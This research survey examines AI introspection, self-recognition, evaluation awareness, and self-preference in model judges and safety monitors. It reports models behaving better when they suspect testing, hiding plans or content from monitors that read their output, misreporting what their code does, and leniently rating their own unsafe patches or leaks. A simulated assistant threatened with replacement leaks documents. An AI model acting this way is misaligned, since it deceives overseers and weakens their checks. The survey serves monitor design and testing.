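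That dispute matters less to the worry about copies than it might seem. A copy is as similar to a model as another model can be, so whatever helps a model predict itself should also help it predict a copy. But *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did not get better at coordinating with copies of themselves. They also struggled to predict long outputs such as stories, which are shorter than an agent's work on a codebase.

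Current models are poor judges of their own abilities. In quick experiments in December 2026, Variengien (*LLMs don't know who they are*, 2026) found that leading models could identify their family but not their version or their tier, such as Haiku or Opus. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of general capability. Letting models use the web and write code to test themselves barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must be a later release.

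Variengien suggests that models base their picture of themselves more on descriptions of older AI systems in their training data than on their own behaviour. If so, a model asked whether it would sabotage a patch might describe what AI systems of a few years ago would have done. The fine-tuning experiments show that a model can sometimes describe itself more accurately, but the researchers trained one narrow tendency into it, while ordinary training shapes thousands at once.

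### Knowing and telling

A state can affect what a model does without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) planted a "pain" state in a model's activations. The state changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable at the point where the answer formed, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Yet apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, none of the paper's ways of asking the model about the state produced more reports of it than matched controls did. A monitor should therefore not take an agent's silence about a motive as evidence that the motive is absent.

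Models can also hold a concept in mind on request without writing about it. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Activations for aquariums rose, and rose more than when the models were told not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, these activations had returned to normal by the final layer, so they had practically no effect on the text, but in the older Claude 3 models they were still visible there. This control need not involve introspection, but it lets a model keep a plan that a monitor reading its output would miss.

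According to 凤凰网, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in normal use.

Models also misreport things that anyone could check. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative tests in which Fable 5.2 claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, which hid a material difference in how the solutions worked. Comparing the claim with the code exposed the problem, but an ordinary monitor would have no such record for checking a false report about an internal state.

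### Awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness differs from introspection because it concerns the model's situation, not its internal states. It is already common. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, 凤凰网 reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figure for the same model as 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The two figures measure different things, because Anthropic counts only cases in which the model's internal activity links the suspicion to a substantive choice. This awareness can change behaviour considerably. When peralice added a line saying that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent.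 A model may also describe itself more favourably, as well as behave better, when it believes it is being tested, so developers should compare its self-reports with what it does in ordinary use.

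## Whether recognition makes model judges favour their own work

Models describe their own tendencies unreliably, but researchers can also observe their behaviour. For example, they can have a model judge score a mix of its own answers and others' and check whether it favours its own.

Developers use model judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human raters would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto rank chatbots by a model judge's verdicts. In training, a model writes several answers, a judge picks the better ones, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights to make such answers more likely.

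A biased leaderboard misleads people who use it to choose a model. Bias in training matters more for safety, because the judge's verdicts shape the next model. If a judge overlooks an insecure shortcut in code because it would have written the same code, it will reward the model in training for taking that shortcut. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, warn that the bias can grow when a model learns from its own feedback. They also describe a worse case in which the model in training ignores the judge's comments and pursues whatever unintended goal the two models share.

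### Which summary is better, and which is yours?

Panickssery and colleagues wanted to know whether a model judge prefers its own text *because* it recognises the text as its own. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, all long superseded. Each model summarised 1,000 XSUM articles in one sentence each and 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles in three or four short highlights each. Each article also came with a human-written summary.

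To measure recognition, the researchers showed a model an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. To measure preference, they asked in a separate prompt which summary was better, without revealing who had written the other one. Each score was the probability that the model gave to its own summary, averaged over the two possible orders. The averaging was needed because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice 25 percent of the time, GPT-3.5's 58 percent and Llama 2's 89 percent. Llama 2 was therefore mostly responding to position.

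GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of the two other models and the human writers with 73.5 percent overall accuracy. Llama 2 also scored above 50 percent overall, but it could effectively distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. The researchers then showed the models one summary at a time, asking whether they had written it and how they rated its quality from one to five. Only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any real degree, and it was extremely reluctant to claim any summary, including its own.

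All three models preferred their own summaries in the paired test, most strongly when the alternative was human. Nobody had rated the summaries independently, so this preference might have been fair. Panickssery and colleagues offer an indirect argument that some of it was not. If two models agreed about quality, the average scores they gave their own summaries against each other's would add up to 1. If GPT-4 gave its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, for example, and GPT-3.5 gave its own 0.5 against GPT-4's, the total would be 1.2. The real scores also added up to more than 1, so each model rated its own summaries higher than the other model did.

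### Training a judge to recognise itself

To test whether recognition causes self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using up to 500 articles for training and another 500 for testing. When trained on all 500, both models exceeded 90 percent accuracy. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different datasets.

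Fine-tuning of any kind might have had this effect, so the researchers also trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. These models' self-preference, too, was about what their recognition scores would predict. The researchers also considered whether training had made the models write better summaries, which they then recognised by their quality. The summaries had not improved, as judges gave them an average score of 0.46 against the originals, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

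Another experiment left the models unchanged and labelled each summary with its author, either correctly or with the labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. This is the most direct evidence for the causal claim, because only the stated author changed and the text stayed the same. But the labels made no clear difference on the CNN articles, or to Llama 2 on either dataset. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can bias a judge in both directions.

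Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial and say that it does not fully validate the causal claim. One reason for caution is that both questions require the model to choose between two summaries, so a model that has just learned to point to its own might keep doing so when the question changes from "which is yours?" to "which is better?" The control tasks do not rule this out, because they taught the models to point to something else. Results from before training avoid this problem. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, the untrained model's confidence in having written a summary and its confidence in that summary being better had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.41. Ignoring ties, the two scores put a random pair of examples in the same order about 70 percent of the time. But anything that makes a summary look both good and familiar would produce the same correlation.

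### Four explanations and what they predict

A judge might favour its own work without recognising it, because the work is easy for the judge to predict, is really better, or contains the same mistakes the judge would make. Each explanation makes a prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | What the judge favours | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Text it takes to be its own | Its verdict changes if only its belief about the author changes |
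| Familiarity | Text it finds predictable | Another author's text gets the same favour if it is equally predictable |
| Real quality | Better text | The preference disappears when its own answer is wrong and the other is right |
| Similarity | Answers that fit its own beliefs | It favours any model that makes the same mistakes, whatever the style |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A judge could also recognise its own work by how familiar the text is, which would make the first two explanations hard to separate.

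### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had eight models judge pairs of responses that people had already compared in Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations. They measured bias as the difference between how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its response and how often it agreed with people who preferred the other model's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5 percent of the time when people preferred its response and 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 points was the largest of the eight, and three of the weaker models were biased against their own responses.

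The figure probably overstates GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88 percent of these comparisons, so the cases it lost may include many close calls and careless votes, where even a fair judge would often disagree with the voter.

To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each response, which is lower the more predictable the text is to the judge. Most of the judges favoured the response with lower perplexity, and four of the six they could test did so more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own response from those that did not. For four of the six judges, the pattern was much the same in both groups, so another model's response did about as well as the judge's own if it was equally predictable, as expected if judges favour familiar text.

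They could not calculate perplexity for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, however, so the explanation remains untested on the judge with the largest bias. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also reacted to perplexity more than people did. But the collection held no responses by these models, so this result shows a preference for predictable text rather than self-preference. Familiarity also can't explain why GPT-4 changed its preference on XSUM when the researchers swapped the labels, since the summaries were as predictable as before.

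### When the judge is wrong

Tasks with checkable answers make it possible to separate bias from good judgment. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. Each model then compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o.

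Models that did better on a task preferred their own answers more, but they were also more accurate judges, so most self-preference in strong models was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B compared two maths answers, only one of which was right, and chose its own, it was correct 97 percent of the time.

But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86 percent of the time in maths and 73 percent on the factual questions, and stronger models generally did this more than weaker ones. The two results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's answer is right in 95 of 100 disputed cases, and the judge chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself, or 96 percent, are correct, but it still misses four of the five mistakes that a monitor is meant to catch.

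When a judge votes for its own wrong answer, the answer's quality cannot explain the vote, but the judge need not have recognised or favoured its own work. A model that made an algebra mistake while solving a problem may well make it again while judging. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by keeping the question and the better answer but replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, it is bad at the question rather than biased towards itself.

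Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. The control accounted for about 90 percent of the self-preference measured in those studies, and around half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The table shows some of the results for questions the judge got wrong. The middle column is the average probability the judge gave to its own answer, and the last column is how much higher this was than for other models' wrong answers.

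| Judge and task | Probability given to its own wrong answer (%) | Excess over other models' wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4, CNN summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2 | −22.8 |

Some bias remains, mostly in larger models. A smaller check, limited to cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer, also found bias, so a shared mistake does not explain all of it. But on the summaries that started this line of research, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior work than another model's.

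Those last results are less reliable than the rest. Summaries have no answer key, so Roytburg and colleagues had GPT-5 decide which were inferior, and each result is based on 59 to 173 summaries. They also did not retest the fine-tuned judges. Panickssery and colleagues may still be right that training a judge to recognise itself makes it favour itself, but it is now doubtful that GPT-4 had much of this bias.

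Chen and colleagues had also found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. With the new control, this benefit was inconsistent, and the bias seemed to increase in Qwen models.

### Relatives and models that make the same mistakes

Self-preference might be one case of a wider preference for similar models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, looked for it within model families. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and rated all 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people rated every answer too. The researchers then fitted this equation, in slightly simplified form:

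judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *s* (if the answer is the judge's own) + *f* (if it is by a relative)

The terms *a* and *b* allow for a judge that gives higher scores than people do or is less sensitive to quality. For example, if *a* = 0, *b* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.25, an answer that people rate 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if another author wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

The real biases were much smaller. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-bias was comparable to a difference of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was enough to matter because nearly all scores lay between 0.9 and 1, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart. *Who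 Judges Matters* (2026) cites newer work by Pombal and colleagues that found a preference for models from the same family even when judges scored answers against a rubric.

A judge may prefer text from other models by the same developer because that text resembles its own, but the preference could also come from imprecise recognition. The best models of late 2026 can identify which developer's model wrote a text far better than they can identify the exact model, so a judge that favoured text it took to be its own would often favour text from another of that developer's models.

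Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested similarity without relying on families. They measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. If both models are right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions. The basic measure is

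similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so if the two models in fact match on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement, and so that it takes account of how confident each model is.

Nine model judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to resemble good judges, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but stayed significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice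 version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent.

The simplest explanation for why judges favour similar models is that they share mistakes. If both models have learned the same falsehood, the judge will mark it as true, without needing to recognise the other model's work or prefer its style. The evidence is a correlation, though, and Goel and colleagues note that establishing a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. Leaderboards commonly leave the judge's own model out of the ranking to keep it fair, but if similarity matters, other models similar to the judge would still have an advantage.

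### Judges that mark themselves down

Some newer models favour their own answers, while others favour answers by other models. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them from 2025, on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good. A judge counted as choosing its own answer only if it did so whichever answer came first. The researchers measured how often this happened and subtracted the rate at which the judge chose a given answer when both were by other models.

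| Judge | Chose its own answer (%) | Chose a given answer by another model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 39.5 | 37.1 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 0.8 | 10.5 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own work and nine did the opposite. Three DeepSeek models gave three different results, so a developer can't assume that a new version of a judge will have the same bias as the last.

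Yang and colleagues intended the subtraction to remove the effect of a judge's style preferences, but it can remove only part of it. If a judge favours bulleted lists and writes them, its own answers will still score above its baseline, because other models use bullets only some of the time. The positive results could therefore reflect style preferences. The negative results are harder to explain by familiarity or similarity, since either should lead a judge to rate its own answers at least as highly as another model's.

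Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have produced this result because it recognised its own answers and judged them more strictly. The related Claude Opus 4.1 was among the better recognisers in the tests by St. Amand and colleagues. However, Yang and colleagues did not measure recognition, and post-training might instead have led the model to prefer answers unlike its own.

### Hiding the author

If recognition causes self-preference, disguising the judge's work should reduce it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason, then judged its own answer against another model's. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

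The lightest disguise used a separate model to replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Thirty human raters compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality. The table gives results for four of the nine judges. The preference columns cover cases where the judge was wrong and the other model was right.

| Judge | Preferred its own wrong answer (%) | After the word swap (%) | Recognised its own answer (%) | After the word swap (%) |
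|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2 | 66.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7 | 68.6 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Swapping two words reduced harmful self-preference by 3 to 7 points, a large effect for such a small change, but most of it remained. Mistral Small fits the recognition explanation poorly. It hardly ever identified its own answer, yet it preferred its own wrong answers as much as the other models did, and the word swap affected it most.

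The judges reacted much more strongly to the swap when the altered answer was their own than when they judged the same pair as outsiders. Mahbub and Feng interpret this as a sign that the swap disrupts recognition. But they got the idea from software that detects AI text by using the fact that small edits raise a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. A judge that merely preferred predictable text would react in the same way, so the word swap can't distinguish recognition from familiarity.

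The heavier disguise had the opposite effect. The judge paraphrased the *other* model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. If style were causing the preference, this should have reduced it further. Instead, the judges chose their own wrong answers more often than they had without any disguise, and also became better at identifying which answer was theirs. With no difference in style to go by, they apparently chose the answer they agreed with, both when asked which was right and when asked which was their own.

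In cases where the judge was wrong, Mahbub and Feng found a correlation of 0.63 between claiming to have written an answer and preferring it. Agreement with the answer could produce both, without either causing the other. Models in the study by Davidson and colleagues likewise tended to claim whichever answer they thought best.

Agreement does not fully explain the preference either. Mahbub and Feng attached an explanation in the judge's own style to the option that the other model had chosen, and the other model's explanation to the judge's option. The three strongest of their original five judges became more inclined to abandon their own incorrect option for the one explained in their own style. Style therefore had some influence even when it conflicted with the judge's belief, although strong models may also write more convincing explanations.

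Code is closer to what a patch reviewer reads. Mahbub and Feng had another model rewrite the judge's programs in a different coding style and kept only the rewrites that produced the same output. When the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had written a faulty program and GPT-3.5 a working one, the rewriting raised the rate at which Llama chose the working program from 23 to 55 percent. The rate at which it recognised its own program stayed at about 14 percent. The sample was small, but here too preference fell without a matching fall in recognition.

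These experiments suggest that recognition plausibly contributes to self-preference, mainly in judges that researchers have trained to recognise themselves or told who wrote what. In ordinary judges, shared mistakes and difficulty with the question explain more of it. Developers can use the word swap as a simple precaution. It raised overall accuracy for six of the nine judges, but lowered DeepSeek V3's by 2.8 points, because disguising an answer also weakens a judge's preference for its own answer when that answer is right. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias more without changing the text. They had judges compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity one at a time and take a majority vote, which cut the bias of the most biased judges by 31.5 percent on average.

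Mahbub and Feng also recommend having several judges vote, excluding the model under evaluation. However, a vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

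## Whether models are lenient when they monitor their own actions

A model judge usually compares several texts, so a preference for its own style can decide the result. A monitor often has to decide whether to allow a single action. Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model makes that decision differently when the action is its own. They based the tests on things developers already do, such as asking a coding agent to review its own pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) or asking an assistant whether its next step is safe.

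### The same action in three places

The experiments varied both where an action appeared (a fresh conversation, the assistant's previous turn or the same turn as the rating) and whether the rating model, another model or a person had produced it. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, none of them newer than 2025. There were three main kinds of task:

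- Models fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in software projects, and rated how correct each patch was. The researchers chose bugs that an older Llama model had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common, and ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked.
- Models rated the security risk of patches, or decided whether to approve them, in projects where a planted comment recommended something unsafe. The researchers kept only the patches that followed the bad advice, so every one contained a vulnerability.
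- Models rated the risk of actions on a computer. Some came from 200 fixed scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. Others came from a simulation in which an assistant threatened with replacement can email confidential documents to outsiders.

On the first task, the AUROC for telling working patches from failing ones fell from 0.99 in a fresh conversation to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next turn and 0.89 when it did so in the same turn. Adding the same number to every rating would not have changed the AUROC. It fell because the bias raised the ratings of failing patches, which a monitor most needs to stop, more than those of working ones.

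The paper is inconsistent about which model gave these ratings. In the text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the monitor, but in a figure caption, GPT-5 rates its own patches and Sonnet 4 is the outside rater. Either way, the fall from 0.99 to 0.89 compares a model with itself. But if the caption is right, the rater also changes in the paper's comparison between a model's own patches and another model's.

In one setting, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch written to follow a planted instruction. This ratio alone doesn't show how often the monitor approves bad patches, since a rise from 2 to 10 percent and a rise from 15 to 75 percent are both fivefold.

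The computer tasks produced rarer but more extreme changes. In a simulated leak, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure of documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Some ratings rose by as much, but five to ten times less often, so random variation can't explain most of the drops.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating code and found no consistent trend in the bias. It sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, which they suggest is because longer reasoning makes the task less like rating something the model has just written.

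Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short exchanges. They did not study agents working for many turns, as real agents do, or the effect of condensing long transcripts to make room for more, which agent software often does. They also had few cases in which a model took a severely harmful action of its own accord. In the computer tasks, they left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action, or took a safer one instead. A model that disowns an action is unlikely to excuse it, so leaving these cases out may make leniency look more common than it is.

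### Stated and implied authorship

Changing the author named in the prompt hardly affected how risky a model rated a patch, as long as the patch stayed in a user's message. The researchers labelled insecure patches as the model's own, as another model's, or not at all, and each model's average ratings in these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Risk ratings dropped much more when the model had actually written the patch and the conversation presented it as the model's earlier output.

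In the coding tasks, the bias mostly appeared only when both of those conditions held. It was much weaker, and often absent, when the patch in the monitor's previous turn came from another model. It also largely disappeared when the monitor's own patch was in a user's message. In a blog post about the work, Khullar and colleagues reported that models rating patches in fresh conversations showed minimal leniency towards their own compared with other models' patches.

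Results on other tasks were less consistent. In the fixed computer scenarios, ratings shifted even though the model had not produced the actions. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20 percent less risky than when they judged it in isolation. For essays the models had not written, ratings shifted in both directions. The paper's ranking shows that only three of ten models became more lenient on average and that Gemma 3 27B became 2.4 points stricter, although its text describes lenient shifts as more common.

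*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* gives a larger role to what judges are told about authorship. Ten models, most of them from 2026, each chose sets of 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 and then rated one another's sets. Because the models chose sentences instead of writing them, writing style could not reveal who had made a set. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than sets labelled "another language model", regardless of who had chosen them. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own.

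The two findings conflict less than they seem to. On a scale from 1 to 7, 0.43 points is about 7 percent of the range, while the half point that Khullar and colleagues treat as small is 5 percent of theirs. Both results could include a modest effect of labels. Labels may also matter more when a judge has little other evidence, as with a set of story elements, which has no right answer. When the same ten judges rated research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the scores for feasibility. Deleting "you wrote this" from a monitor's prompt will therefore help little if the patch is still in the monitor's own turn.

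### Recognition or commitment

Khullar and colleagues think models recognise their own answers in some way, because the same format has much less effect on another model's patch. They also describe writing the patch as a commitment that biases the model's later judgment, much as people defend a choice because they made it.

Neither recognition by style nor shared blind spots can fully explain the leniency. A patch has the same style in a fresh conversation, where the leniency was minimal. A monitor that failed to understand a mistake would miss it everywhere, but in fresh conversations the ratings were almost perfect. The bias seems to depend on the combination of the text and its position. The drop in entropy that G. and Lindsey measured was likewise largest when a model's own answer appeared in the assistant's turn, although their experiment did not involve ratings.

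A model can stick to its earlier answer even when that answer has no style to recognise. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change…* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. The model answered with a single letter, received advice supposedly from another model, and then gave a final answer. The researchers either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent when it couldn't. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer.

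To test whether the model was simply sticking to whatever answer it could see, Kumaran and colleagues told it that the first answer had come from a different model. The effect vanished, and the model changed its mind in 33.2 percent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. Being told who wrote the answer evidently mattered. It may be easier to cancel a commitment by attributing the answer to someone else than to create one by writing "you wrote this" above a patch in a user's message.

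The model also usually abandoned an answer attributed to it when the mistake was obvious. In another test, it had to pick the even number from a pair, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when its real answer was shown.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a large effect of position with errors that the models had not made. Tsui placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right answer. The size of the blind spot is

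blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's turn / success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when errors appear in its own turn instead of in user messages. For example, a model that recovers from 80 percent of errors in user messages but only 28 percent of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65 percent. The average blind spot across 14 open-weight models without a reasoning step was 64.5 percent.

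Leniency may not explain all of that gap. A model has to reply to a user's message, so it has a chance to point out an error there. When the error is in its own turn, nobody has asked it to check, and it can end the turn without doing so. Tsui could not vary who wrote the error separately from where it appeared in the conversation, and so limits the claim to conversational role. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, which suggests that the models could often find the mistake but did not start checking for it.

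Tsui traces this blind spot to training. The example dialogues commonly used in post-training almost never show a speaker correcting itself, while the training data of reasoning models contains many such corrections. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76 percent. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning doesn't reliably help, but they studied a different task. A model may have learned to stop and correct itself while solving a problem without becoming any stricter when it scores a finished solution.

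In two small models, Tsui also found a direction in the activations that distinguished an error in the model's own turn from the same error in a user's message. Subtracting this direction made the models correct more of the errors in their own turns. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

Commitment or position alone can thus produce something like leniency, and in code the effect is much stronger when the text is also the model's own. It is less clear whether recognition causes the extra leniency, because Khullar and colleagues inferred recognition from the ratings instead of measuring how well each model could identify its own patches. A better test would measure both recognition and leniency, then change only the model's ability to recognise its work.

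### Why fixed test cases miss the bias

A developer testing a monitor will probably collect good and bad actions, paste them into the monitor's prompt and count the mistakes. This off-policy test can miss the bias even if it uses the same prompt format as the finished product. When Khullar and colleagues used patches from another model, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the next-turn and same-turn formats.

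A monitor needs a pass mark, and if a developer sets it using the wrong test, the monitor can miss far more failing patches than a fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89 suggests. As an illustration, if the ratings of working and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.99 means that their averages are 3.29 standard deviations apart. With a pass mark halfway between the averages, the monitor flags 95 percent of failing patches and wrongly flags 5 percent of working ones.

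Now suppose the monitor rates its own patches in the next turn and only the failing ones get higher ratings. An AUROC of 0.92 means the average ratings of passing and failing patches are 1.99 standard deviations apart, so the failing patches' average has risen by 1.30. The pass mark is now only about 0.34 standard deviations above that average, down from 1.65.

| Where the monitor's own patch appears | AUROC | Failing patches caught, with the pass mark unchanged |
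|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | 95% |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 63% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 54% |

Real ratings won't fit two curves exactly, so the last column shows only how large the loss could be. The monitor catches even fewer failing patches if the ratings of working patches also rise, as they did to a lesser extent in the experiment.

An on-policy test avoids this problem. The developer lets the agent produce its own patches, asks it to rate them in the format the product will use, and then has the same model rate them again in a fresh conversation. A consistent gap between the two sets of ratings reveals the bias even if nobody knows which patches are bad. Severe cases are harder to find because a well-behaved agent rarely produces them, and taking them from another model would make the test off-policy again. One way to get them is to plant comments that provoke the agent into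 making dangerous mistakes of its own.

### Rating in a fresh conversation

As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues propose copying the transcript and the action into a new conversation and asking for the rating there. They acknowledge that developers might prefer a follow-up question because it is easy to build and takes less computation. With a follow-up question, the software can reuse the stored results of the model's earlier processing, while in a new conversation the model has to read everything again.

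There is little independent evidence on how much reviewing in a fresh session helps. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had the same model look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the review finds. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent and a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7 percent, significantly worse than the fresh-session review.

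This is a small study by one author, and the result depends on excluding one run whose records Song could not verify. With that run included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than the single review too. Planted errors are also off-policy, so the findings of Khullar and colleagues suggest the benefit should be small. The fresh reviewer saw only the finished piece, whereas Khullar and colleagues would also give it the transcript, which a monitor may need to tell whether a user asked for a risky action.

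A fresh conversation doesn't help a model find mistakes it doesn't understand. Tsui showed models errors from their own earlier answers as if someone else had made them, and the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to find some of the rest. Using a different model may help more with such errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up with the same 30 pieces, found that one fresh review by Claude and one by another developer's model together caught 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two fresh reviews by Claude. The combination was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a more independent one.

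### Training a model to confess

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI published a different approach, which trains a model to follow its main answer with an honest "confession" in the original conversation. The training rewards the confession for honesty independently of the answer (*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, 2026). A model that cheats on a programming task might still be rewarded for the code, but it gains nothing by hiding the cheating in its confession. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour.

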